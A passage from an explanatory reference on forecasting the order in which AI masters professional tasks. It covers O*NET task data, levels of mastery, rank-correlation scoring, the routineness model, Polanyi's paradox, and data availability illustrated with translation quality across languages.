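# Predicting Which Professional Tasks AI Masters First

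## Tasks, levels of mastery and how to test a predicted order

For more than twenty years, economists and AI researchers have tried to predict which kinds of work machines will take over, and in what order. They usually look at features of the work itself. For example, a payroll clerk's work might be automated before a trial lawyer's because the clerk mostly follows written rules and the lawyer mostly doesn't. Four features come up often: how routine a task is, how much recorded data exists on it, how easily the result can be checked, and how much sensing and physical skill it takes. These features do not all predict the same order. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasting methods and found that they agreed remarkably little, and that researchers had barely begun to check them against real outcomes.

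### Tasks and jobs

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) gives the standard definition of a task, "a unit of work activity that produces output", and defines a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and technology usually takes over some of them and changes others. In Autor's airport example, kiosks now hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, while computers help the agents find another flight for a passenger and issue the new ticket. We can therefore say whether machines have automated issuing boarding passes, but not whether they have automated "the gate agent".

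The choice of unit also changes the estimates a lot. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and put about half of US employment at high risk of automation. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues reworked the estimate using what individual workers reported doing, and put the high-risk share at 9% across OECD countries, according to Epoch AI.

Most of this research draws its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 31.0 holds 18,838 task statements, each tied to one occupation, according to O\*NET's *Task Statements*. Surveyed workers and experts rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale; the rest are "supplemental".

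The entry for *Radiologists*, for example, lists fifteen core tasks, one of which is interpreting scans. Others are writing up the findings, taking patients' histories, conferring with other doctors, explaining risks to patients, instructing staff, and treating complications such as bleeding. Image-guided biopsies are among the supplemental tasks. Software that interpreted every scan perfectly would still not do most of the tasks on this list.

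Two weaknesses of O\*NET affect any test built on it. First, its task statements can be too broad. A single statement for radiologists covers MRI, CT, PET, mammography and ultrasound, and AI could be good at one of these and poor at another. Second, its task ratings can be out of date. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new task ratings for roughly 80 to 100 of the 923 occupations in each yearly round, so updating them all takes about a decade. Jobs change faster than that. Autor points to German surveys in which most of the change in what people did at work between 1979 and 1999 happened within occupations, where a fixed list of tasks cannot capture it.

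### Three levels of mastery

"AI has mastered this task" can mean at least three things. At level 1, AI matches professionals in a controlled test. At level 2, professionals accept its output on realistic work without edits. At level 3, it does the work in routine use without a person checking each case.

For a level 1 test of chest X-ray reading, researchers collect films whose correct reading they already know, show them to the software and to radiologists, and compare the errors. A program can pass for one finding, such as a collapsed lung, and fail for another. Commercial products have moved beyond the laboratory, but only in a supporting role. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software that finds and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. The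 clearance is for help with detection, and a radiologist still reads the film.

Level 2 is judged on the whole written report, and the natural measure is how many drafts a radiologist signs without changing a word. Aidoc's First Read tool writes such drafts. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the tool received the designation in June, which speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow sale. Aidoc has since released a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). An independent specialist reviewed the reports without knowing which ones radiologists had prepared with First Read. The study measures the radiologist and the software together, so even an excellent result would not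 establish level 2, and the tool remains investigational.

Level 3 exists in some places. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that since September 2026 a European certificate has allowed software from the company Vara to report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. Breast screening is a neighboring task, the certificate covers only exams where there is nothing to find, and clinics may choose not to use the software this way. Level 3 depends on regulators, insurers and employers as well as on the software, so it can come many years after level 1. Two people can disagree about whether the same AI product "can read X-rays" because one means level 1 and the other means level 3.

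### Capability, exposure and adoption

Capability is what AI can do, and we can test it by having AI attempt tasks. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios from O\*NET tasks in nine occupations and ran the model Kimi-k2.5 through them. The model got the general course of the work right but often got details wrong, such as which software tool to call.

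Exposure is what raters think AI could do. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use the common definition, under which a task is exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. They had seven AI models apply this definition to 18,796 pairings of a task with an occupation. They warn that exposure is not the same as adoption or displacement, and that it is not a wage forecast. It also differs from mastery, because a worker who finishes in half the time may still be doing much of the work, and a rater's opinion that this is possible can't replace a trial.

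Adoption is what people use AI for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared exposure ratings with records of Claude use in early 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, raters judged that AI could speed up 94% of the tasks, but Claude use covered 33%. Raters also scored authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed up this task in theory, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a human to verify the result can limit use.

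Low use is therefore weak evidence of low capability. Mouchel and colleagues found recorded Claude use for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match, and they note that workers on the other tasks may just use a different product, as lawyers do with specialist legal services. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish four nested layers: what AI could do, what existing tools make usable, what workers use, and what they have handed over to an AI agent as part of a set workflow. For testing which tasks AI masters first, trials and actual service are better evidence than exposure ratings or usage logs.

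### How models learn, and the four predictors

Two of the four predictors depend on how developers train today's models, which happens in roughly two stages. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, developers have it predict each next word (strictly, each next word fragment) in an enormous store of recorded text, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough of this, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a legal memo or a computer program. Image models learn from recorded pictures in a broadly similar way. At this stage, models learn only from what people have recorded.

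Next, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Because the method needs a huge number of attempts, it works best where grading takes little time or money and is hard to fool.

The four predictors can now be stated.

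- Routineness is the degree to which a task follows explicit rules that a programmer could write down, and it dates from a time when programmers had to write them down.
- Data availability is the amount of recorded, machine-readable examples of the task that AI can train on, which bears on the first stage of training.
- Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably somebody can judge a proposed result right or wrong, which bears on reinforcement learning.
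- Sensorimotor demand is the degree to which a task needs perception, movement and dexterity in the physical world, where the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines struggle with what toddlers find easy.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, grants that extrapolating from AI's current abilities often works better for tasks it already does at some minimal level. For tasks AI cannot yet do, he argues, forecasters should reason from underlying properties such as training data and the cost of a reward signal. His evidence is a table from 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, programming and mathematics. This is a good argument against naive extrapolation, but deciding which features to use still requires a test.

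### Ten test tasks

| Task | Field | Output to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a payroll | Office | Correct pay and deductions for each employee |
| Writing a program that must pass tests | Office | Working code |
| Reading a chest X-ray | Medicine | A report of the findings |
| Diagnosing from a case | Medicine | The name of the disease |
| Removing a gallbladder | Medicine, physical | A completed operation |
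| Finding the legal authorities on a point | Law | The relevant statutes and decisions |
| Drafting a brief | Law | A written argument for a court |
| Driving a taxi | Physical | A safe trip |
| Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description | Repair trade | The name of the fault |
| Wiring a new house | Building trade, physical | Safe, working circuits |

These ten tasks cover medicine, law and physical work, plus two office tasks. They do not follow O\*NET's wording because it sometimes divides work too finely and sometimes too coarsely. The entry for *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* splits a payroll run into compiling time sheets, computing wages, reconciling discrepancies and issuing the checks. For electricians, O\*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 47-2111.00* puts assembling, installing, testing and maintaining wiring, appliances and fixtures into one sentence.

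More important, the predictors give different orders for the ten tasks. Wiring a house looks like an early task for AI to master if we go by rules and checking, because electricians follow a written code and can test a circuit with a meter in seconds. By physical skill it looks like one of the last, because it involves drilling through joists and pulling cable through walls. Reading an X-ray looks late by rules, since radiologists cannot fully explain how they recognize a suspicious shadow, but early by available data, since hospitals archive films and reports together. Some of the tasks also come in pairs from one line of work. Diagnosing a boiler fault and wiring a house both belong to the building and repair trades, but only wiring requires manual work.

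### Scoring a predicted order

To test a predictor, rank the tasks from earliest to latest as the predictor would have them, rank them again by when AI reached a given level of mastery, and measure how well the two orders match. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks. The result runs from 1 for identical orders, through about 0 for unrelated ones, to -1 for exact opposites. An invented example with five tasks:

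| Task | Predicted rank | Observed rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 - (6 × 4) / (5 × (25 - 1)) = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

Five items can fall into 120 different orders, and eight of those would score 0.8 or better, so a random guess does this well about one time in fifteen. Ten tasks give a better test, though ten is still few, and chance alone gives a correlation above roughly 0.65 or below roughly −0.65 about 5% of the time. Ties also complicate the calculation, because several tasks may get the same rating on a feature, and all the tasks AI has not mastered yet share last place. The short formula is exact only without ties. With ties, one gives tied tasks the average of the ranks they occupy and computes an ordinary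 correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The score also doesn't take dates into account. A predictor could get the order perfectly right without indicating whether AI will master the last task in 2028 or 2080. Epoch AI points out that most published methods have the same limit because, except for surveys that ask experts to name a year, they only rate tasks relative to each other.

### Three traps

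It is easy to pick tasks that make a favorite theory look good. Autor worries about this kind of discretion in his own field. A 2009 release of O\*NET had 400 rating scales, so anyone building a measure of routine work had to choose among them. The ten tasks in the table have the same problem, because anyone who draws up such a list in 2026 already knows a good deal about how AI has done on each one. Including tasks for which the predictors give different answers helps somewhat, because the selection alone can't make one predictor right on all of them. Ten tasks chosen with knowledge of the results can show where a predictor fails, but they cannot prove one right.

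Predictors are also correlated. Work done on a computer tends to leave records, often allows a quick check and requires little physical skill. When AI does well at programming, data availability, verifiability and low sensorimotor demand are all possible explanations, and we learn almost nothing about which of them mattered. To separate them, we need tasks where one feature is favorable and another is not, rather than more tasks like programming.

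The easiest mistake to miss is rating a task's features in hindsight. In 2013 Autor listed truck driving among the kinds of work that had proven extremely hard to automate. A rater who has since ridden in a driverless taxi may well rate the same task as having clear traffic rules and plentiful recordings. Some of those recordings exist only because companies had already decided to automate driving and collected them, so a rating made today of how much data exists partly measures how hard people have tried to automate the task. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of how AI has affected demand for different kinds of work, acknowledges this problem. Using older or newer O\*NET task descriptions made almost no difference to its scores (the two versions correlate at 0.998), but the judgment of what AI can do dates from 2026, so the paper does not treat it as a measure taken before the shock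 of 2022. The best protection is to use definitions and ratings published before the outcome was known. For routineness these go back to 2003, but for the newer predictors the record is much shorter.

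## Routineness

The idea that machines take over routine work first goes back at least to a 1960 essay by Herbert Simon. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave it its standard form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They wanted to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Other economists called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", but the term didn't explain it. The 2003 paper's explanation is that computers follow explicit rules, so they replace people in work whose rules somebody can write down and make people more productive in much of the rest.

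### The model

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" uses the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, as its first example of a computer. Later computers are much faster and cheaper, but they also follow stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. A task is therefore "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "non-routine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code.

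Whether a task is routine has little to do with how hard people find it. Calculating a ship's latitude and longitude with standard navigation aids counts as routine, but reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal check does not, even though most adults do it without thinking.

Autor and colleagues combined this distinction with a more familiar one, between information work and manual work, and predicted what computers would do in each of the four resulting categories.

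| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers largely replace workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers largely replace workers. | Janitorial services, truck driving. Computers make little difference either way. |

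The economic part of the model describes what happens as computers get cheaper. Output *Q* depends on routine labor, computers and non-routine labor:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here *L_R* is routine labor, *C* is computer capital, *L_N* is non-routine labor, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Computers and routine labor are added together inside the brackets, so either can replace the other. No firm will pay a routine worker more than a computer would cost for the same output, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing. But routine and non-routine work are multiplied together, so when cheaper computing increases the amount of routine work done, each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable.

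Suppose β is one half and the price of computing halves. Firms will then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine work. The routine wage halves, the non-routine wage doubles, and some workers switch from routine to non-routine work. Computers supply all the extra routine input and also replace the workers who switched.

The model is limited as a forecasting tool because only the price of computing changes in it, while the line between what computers can and can't do stays fixed. It therefore sorts tasks into two groups without ranking the tasks within either group. The paper does not treat the line as permanent, however. In it, non-routine cognitive tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization, and a footnote mentions neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little role.

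### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

To test the model, Autor and colleagues tracked what people did at work over four decades. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET, in which government examiners who visited workplaces had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. They picked one scale for each of five kinds of work and combined the ratings with census and survey data on how many people held each job. They expressed every score as a percentile of the 1960 distribution, so 50 is the 1960 average.

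| Kind of work | Scale used to measure it | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | 46.2 | 41.3 |

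Both kinds of routine work grew during the 1960s and then declined, while analytic and interactive work rose. Non-routine manual work also declined, but in every decade and fastest in the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect on it.

The timing supports the model. Industries where computer use grew faster also moved away from routine cognitive work faster, and this relationship strengthened over time. The regression coefficient was −3.9 for the 1960s, too small to distinguish from zero, then −11.0 for the 1970s, −13.9 for the 1980s and −17.6 for 1990 to 1998. Rising education among workers explains little of this shift, since about 92% of the decline in routine cognitive work that the researchers linked to computers took place among people with the same level of schooling.

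The paper also includes something close to a forecast test. For each of 140 industries, it compares the share of work that was routine in 1960 with the share of workers who used a computer in 1997. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, about 19 percentiles higher in computer use. However, routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The occupational ratings came from 1977, so nobody could have made quite this forecast in 1960. The test also measures the adoption of computers rather than their capability.

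Another problem is that none of the five scales measures whether a programmer could write down the rules. Finger dexterity represents routine manual work, and the dictionary's examples of it include packing eggs and attaching hands to watch faces. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor replaced these scales with O\*NET-based indices, which *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) describes as standard. Their routine cognitive index combines the importance of repeating the same tasks, the importance of being exact, and how structured the work is. Their routine manual index combines repetitive motions, controlling machines, and a work pace set by equipment.

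These ratings are easy to collect, and they track the kinds of jobs that computers and industrial machines took over in the late twentieth century. But work can be repetitive, like a hotel cleaner's, or extremely exact, like a surgeon's, without following rules that someone can write down.

### Polanyi's paradox

Much of the work people do every day follows rules that nobody can write down. The 2003 paper explained this by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace the skill of a driver. In 2014 Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and made it the center of his account of the labor market. A programmer has to tell the computer exactly what to do, and so cannot program a task if the people who do it cannot say how they do it.

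Autor used the paradox to explain why employment had grown at the top and bottom of the wage scale and shrunk in the middle. Computers had taken over much of the codifiable work in offices and factories, which tended to pay mid-range wages. Two kinds of tasks had resisted them. Abstract tasks, which call for problem-solving, intuition and persuasion, are common in professional and managerial jobs. Manual tasks that call for adaptability, visual recognition and dealing with people in person are common in cleaning, catering and care. Anyone who had ranked jobs by required education would have expected losses at the bottom, so routineness was clearly the better predictor for the decades up to about 2010.

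Autor also described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the environment until a simple machine can work in it, as they do in factories, or they can build machines that learn from human examples the rules that people apply but cannot state. He doubted that learning machines would get very far soon.

### What happened to the non-routine examples

The 2003 grid predates today's AI, and three of its non-routine examples correspond to tasks on the list of ten.

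AI has mastered driving more fully than the other examples. The 2003 paper listed steering a car through city traffic as a task that programmed rules could not handle, and companies now run taxis in city traffic with nobody at the wheel. AI has mastered medical diagnosis at level 1, since it matches doctors on written cases, though doctors remain responsible for patients. It has mastered legal writing only in part, since language models draft briefs and contracts but lawyers still check and correct them. The check-reading example was already out of date when the paper appeared, because Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that their neural network was reading several million checks a day.

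Routineness also clearly failed to predict AI's progress with language. To show how little computers understood, the 2003 paper quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that idioms and metaphors derailed language programs. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reported that demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, had dropped by 20% to 50% in online freelance markets.

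These tasks fell because learning from examples does not require anyone to write the rules. Take the chest X-ray. Radiologists cannot tell a programmer exactly what a suspicious shadow looks like, but a learning program needs only films *x* and the findings *y* that radiologists gave for them. Training searches for the numbers *w* inside a model *f* that make its mistakes as small as possible on average:

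$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of films, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the radiologist's. Engineers choose the general form of the model and the penalty, but nobody writes rules about shadows. The method needs only labels, which radiologists can provide without explaining how they reached them. Polanyi's observation about human knowledge is still true, but it no longer prevents automation, because people can demonstrate skills they cannot describe. Developers now need a large supply of examples or a reliable way to score the machine's attempts.

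The 2003 model's claim that machines do routine tasks first is useful for forecasting only if "routine" means following rules that a person could write by hand. With that meaning, the claim was wrong about driving, diagnosis and translation. One could defend the model by saying that these tasks were routine all along, since a trained neural network carries out arithmetic instructions and so in some sense follows explicit rules. But then every task would become routine once a machine did it, and the claim would be true by definition.

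The economist Daniel Susskind has pressed this criticism hardest. In *Re-thinking the capabilities of machines in economics*, last revised in 2018, he argues that the 2003 hypothesis often led economists to underestimate what machines could do, and he proposes a broader hypothesis that includes the old one as a special case. Some of their predictions failed within the year. In 2013 economists named taking orders in a restaurant as a task that was hard to automate, and later that year the American chains Chili's and Applebee's announced they were installing 100,000 tablets for customers to order and pay on. In 2015 Autor named identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another task that was hard to automate, and an app that could do it came out the same year.

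Only the bird app is evidence about learning, though. A restaurant tablet has customers press buttons, which turns a non-routine conversation into a routine form, so it doesn't need to understand speech or read faces. "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) anticipated such workarounds, pointing out that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. So a forecaster who rates a task as people do it now can go wrong even if machines never learn anything, because a firm may redesign the task until a machine can do it by following rules.

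In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind describes a "collapse in applicability" of the routine distinction and suggests we assume machines will take on more and more tasks gradually, relentlessly and unpredictably. He is right that the distinction did not hold, but its failures don't justify "unpredictably". Routineness is one feature that gave wrong forecasts for part of the grid, and other features may do better.

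### Laundry and hotel rooms

Folding laundry and cleaning hotel rooms seem to contradict the prediction that machines will master routine work first. People do these chores the same way every day, almost without thinking, and most of us would call them routine. Yet machines still do them badly, and hotels still employ many cleaners.

The model uses "routine" for tasks that a machine can do by following explicit rules, so work that is habitual for a person can still be non-routine. Autor and colleagues classify janitorial work as non-routine manual. A cleaner's checklist (strip the bed, change the towels, empty the bin) is easy to write down, but a programmer would have to specify what to do in every contingency, and a used hotel room presents an enormous number of them. A towel may be on the rail, behind the door or half under the bed, crumpled differently each time.

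The model also explains the exceptions. A footnote cites Simon's point that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Industrial laundries can fold sheets by machine because sheets are flat and come in a few standard sizes, and workers feed them in by the edge. A pile of mixed clothes has none of this regularity. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine for the same reason, even though a windshield is heavy and fragile.

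The definition correctly puts cleaning in the late group, but the evidence suggests that the lack of written rules is not what makes it late. Legal cases also vary endlessly, and no programmer could list every contingency in a brief, yet learning from examples coped with that variety. It also coped with much of the variety of city streets, where the machine only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Cleaning a hotel room differs in its sensorimotor demand, because the machine has to handle many different objects, some of them soft, in places nobody has arranged for it.

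For the manual tasks in the grid, then, routineness gives the right prediction largely with the help of another predictor, physical skill. Routineness still adds something, because assembly and cleaning both take hands and eyes, but machines took over much of assembly because engineers could control the surroundings. A measure of dexterity alone would miss that difference. For the cognitive tasks, physical skill doesn't help, and routineness gave the wrong predictions for diagnosis and translation.

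### What can be said for routineness now

Routineness was a good predictor of which tasks computers could do when people wrote the programs by hand. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs around 1980 should have looked at whether a task amounted to transforming information by a fixed, easily specified procedure, as in typing and bookkeeping, because people could write programs for such tasks. Developers now specify an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, so Karpathy would look at whether a machine can check the result. On this view, the 2003 paper was right about hand-written software, but its readers were wrong to apply it to trained software.

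Hand-written programs can still handle every task they could in 1980, however, usually more cheaply and reliably than a neural network. High routineness is therefore still a good reason to expect early automation, but low routineness, once a reason to expect late automation, is now a weak predictor. Frey and Osborne took a similar view in 2013, when they assumed that pattern recognition would let machines do much more than routine work.

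Some current measures seem to support the routine model even more strongly. Clerical work ranks highest in the RL Feasibility Index, a 2026 ranking of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, as the 2003 grid would suggest. But rule-following work tends to have a right answer that can be checked with the same rules, so clerical work may rank first as much because it is easy to check as because it follows rules. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the main AI exposure measures and found that they converge on high-wage jobs, whereas the routine model located the losses in the middle of the pay scale.

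Today's clerical jobs may also be less routine than their titles suggest, because computers have been taking over their codifiable parts for half a century. Autor and colleagues found this shift within occupations as well as between them. From 1977 to 1991, jobs where computer use grew faster lost more of their routine cognitive content. A payroll clerk in 2026 spends less time multiplying hours by wages and more time finding out why a time sheet is wrong. If AI now takes over that remaining work, it would be because machines can learn tasks that are hard to codify, even though the occupation looks routine.

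### Ratings of the ten test tasks

The ratings below are based only on the definition. Those for diagnosis, legal writing and driving follow the 2003 grid, and the others are judgments made for this reference.

| Task | Routineness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a payroll | High | Contracts and tax tables fix almost every step |
| Writing a program that must pass tests | Low | Tests define success, but no rules lead from a request to working code |
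| Reading a chest X-ray | Low | Radiologists cannot fully state how they recognize a finding |
| Diagnosing from a case | Low | Non-routine in the 2003 grid |
| Removing a gallbladder | Low | The steps are standard, but anatomy and bleeding vary |
| Finding the legal authorities on a point | Medium | Citations and court rank follow rules; relevance takes judgment |
| Drafting a brief | Low | Legal writing is non-routine in the 2003 grid |
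| Driving a taxi | Low | City driving is non-routine in the 2003 paper |
| Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description | Medium | Manuals contain fault charts, but customers describe symptoms loosely |
| Wiring a new house | Medium | The electrical code fixes what to install, not how to get cable through a particular frame |

Wiring is the most debatable entry, since the code book alone would suggest high and the drilling alone low.

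The predicted order puts payroll first, legal research, boiler diagnosis and house wiring tied for second, and the other six tasks tied for last. Because of these ties, the rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.87 if AI masters the ten tasks at ten different times, even when no result contradicts a rating. The predictor is also too coarse to distinguish between many professional tasks. It puts writing a program, reading an X-ray and removing a gallbladder in the same group, with no indication of which AI will master first.

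## Data availability

Programming, X-ray reading and gallbladder surgery are equally routine, but they differ in how much data is available for learning them. Programmers publish code together with the tests it has to pass, and hospitals file each X-ray with the radiologist's report. A gallbladder operation leaves a written note and sometimes a video, but neither records the surgeon's hand movements. If machines learn skills from examples, they should first master the tasks with the most recorded examples.

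### What counts as data on a task

This predictor is the number of recorded, machine-readable examples of the task being done. Each example pairs the information the worker had with what the worker then did or produced, such as a chest X-ray and the report on it. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's 2017 rubric for judging which work suits machine learning includes much the same criterion, that large digital collections of matched inputs and outputs exist.

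Text about a task doesn't count as data on performing it. A plumbing manual explains how to solder a joint, and a language model trained on it can answer questions about soldering, but the manual contains no record of anyone soldering.

Data availability also excludes feedback on attempts. Software tests can check a program without containing a solution, so a model can learn from them by trial and error even if nobody has solved the problem. A filed brief shows how a lawyer argued one dispute, but it can't be used to score an argument about another. An occupation can have plenty of feedback but few records. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates the work of power plant operators as well suited to reinforcement learning because its outcomes are easy to check and its setting is easy to simulate, although it involves very little text.

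Many common tasks leave little data for AI to learn from. Plumbers solder an enormous number of joints every year, but usually the only record is an invoice, which doesn't show how the plumber held the torch or decided the joint was hot enough. Lawyers write nearly everything down, but legal privilege, which protects confidential dealings between lawyer and client, prevents AI developers from collecting most of it. Developers can collect the briefs that lawyers file in court, but not the memo advising the client to settle or the arguments the lawyer tried and dropped.

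### Why more examples lower error

When there are few examples, many different settings of a model's numbers fit them equally well, and most of those settings give wrong answers on new cases. Suppose that in a hundred X-rays, every film showing a collapsed lung comes from a portable machine. The model may learn to recognize the machine instead of the collapsed lung. Ten thousand more films will include collapsed lungs from other machines, and training on them will make the model rely less on this shortcut. Larger collections also contain more rare cases. A finding that appears once in 5,000 films will probably be missing from a collection of 1,000, but a collection of a million will have about 200 examples.

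Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, summarize the measurements on language models with a simple formula:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{1}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and α and β are positive constants. Developers can increase *N* by buying more computing power. Once *N* is very large, the first term nearly disappears and the amount of data determines the error. Returns from adding data diminish quickly. If β were 0.3, doubling the data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about ten times as much data.

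### How automated tasks can feed the next ones

Farboodi and colleagues, who are economists at MIT, built a model of an economy in which data decides which tasks machines do. Data in the model is specific to a task, since records of financial modeling do not train a surgical robot. It also builds up as a by-product of work, so each unit of a task that anyone completes, worker or machine, adds to the stock of data on that task:

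$$D_i(t) = D_i(0) + \int_0^t y_i(s)\,ds$$

where *y* is the output of task *i*. Finally, data on one task can help with another. The effective data for task *i* is a weighted sum over all tasks *j*, and the weight *W(i, j)* measures how useful data on *j* is for *i*:

$$A_i = \int W(i,j)\,D_j\,dj$$

The paper expects a language model trained on composing emails to do well at copywriting too, but not at mathematical proofs or steering a car. A machine's productivity at task *i* is then

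$$\psi_i = f_i\,A_i^{\eta}$$

The exponent η is between 0 and 1, which gives diminishing returns. The term *f* measures how much each task benefits from its data. Firms use a machine for a task when it costs less than a worker.

At first, machines do only the tasks with enough data for machines to be cheaper than people. Doing those tasks produces more data, which makes the machines better at them. Workers also generate data on the tasks they still do, and that data helps train the machines that replace them. If the economy needs all the tasks and cannot easily substitute one for another, better machines also make machine time cheaper relative to wages, so firms automate the next task. Spillovers can speed this up, because data from an automated task makes machines better at neighboring tasks that people still do.

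Without spillovers, automation may stall partway if firms can easily substitute one task for another, as capital crowds into the tasks that already have the most data. Spillovers prevent this stall if they connect every task to every other, directly or through other tasks. However, a closely linked group of tasks may supply one another with data for a long time before much useful data reaches the rest of the economy.

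The paper also derives how fast automation proceeds, assuming no spillovers, a fixed stock of capital and tasks that are not too easy to swap. Let γ be the share of tasks that machines do. The remaining workers spread over a share 1 − γ, so their output per task is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). A machine's output per task grows as *D* to the power η. At the boundary a machine and a worker cost the same, and the economy uses equal amounts of the two tasks on either side, so 1 − γ must shrink as *D* to the power −η. Data accumulates at the rate of output, which itself grows as *D* to the power η. Solving that equation gives *D* proportional to *t* to the power 1/(1 − η), and therefore, in the long run,

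$$1-\gamma_t \;\propto\; t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

The share of tasks left to labor falls as a power law with a long tail. With η at 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, the exponent is −1/4, so the share halves each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 10 years, they would still do 5% after 160. With η at 0.5, they would reach 5% after 20 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on η, which the paper assumes rather than measures. Before the tail, automation proceeds at a roughly steady pace on the data already in stock, and in the paper's illustration it slows down only when machines do about 95% of tasks. If capital can accumulate, growth instead becomes explosive.

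Spillovers are the most useful idea here for predicting the order in which machines take over tasks. Without them, the order depends on how productive the data makes machines at each task. With spillovers, a task with few records of its own can come before one with more, if neighboring tasks have plenty. But we can't learn from the model whether data matters more than other features of a task. It assumes data matters and includes everything else in *f*, even how easily people can verify the work, which the paper suggests may speed up the accumulation of data.

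### Machine translation as a test

To test the predictor properly, we would hold the task fixed and vary only the data. Translation comes close, because translating an English sentence into German is nearly the same task as translating it into Fijian, but far more recorded text exists in German.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 AI models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three other models then compared the resulting English with the original, so the judges did not need to know Fijian, for example. On a sample of 300 sentences, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the average scores of three professional linguists. The researchers estimated how much text models train on in each language from that language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

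| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Translation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

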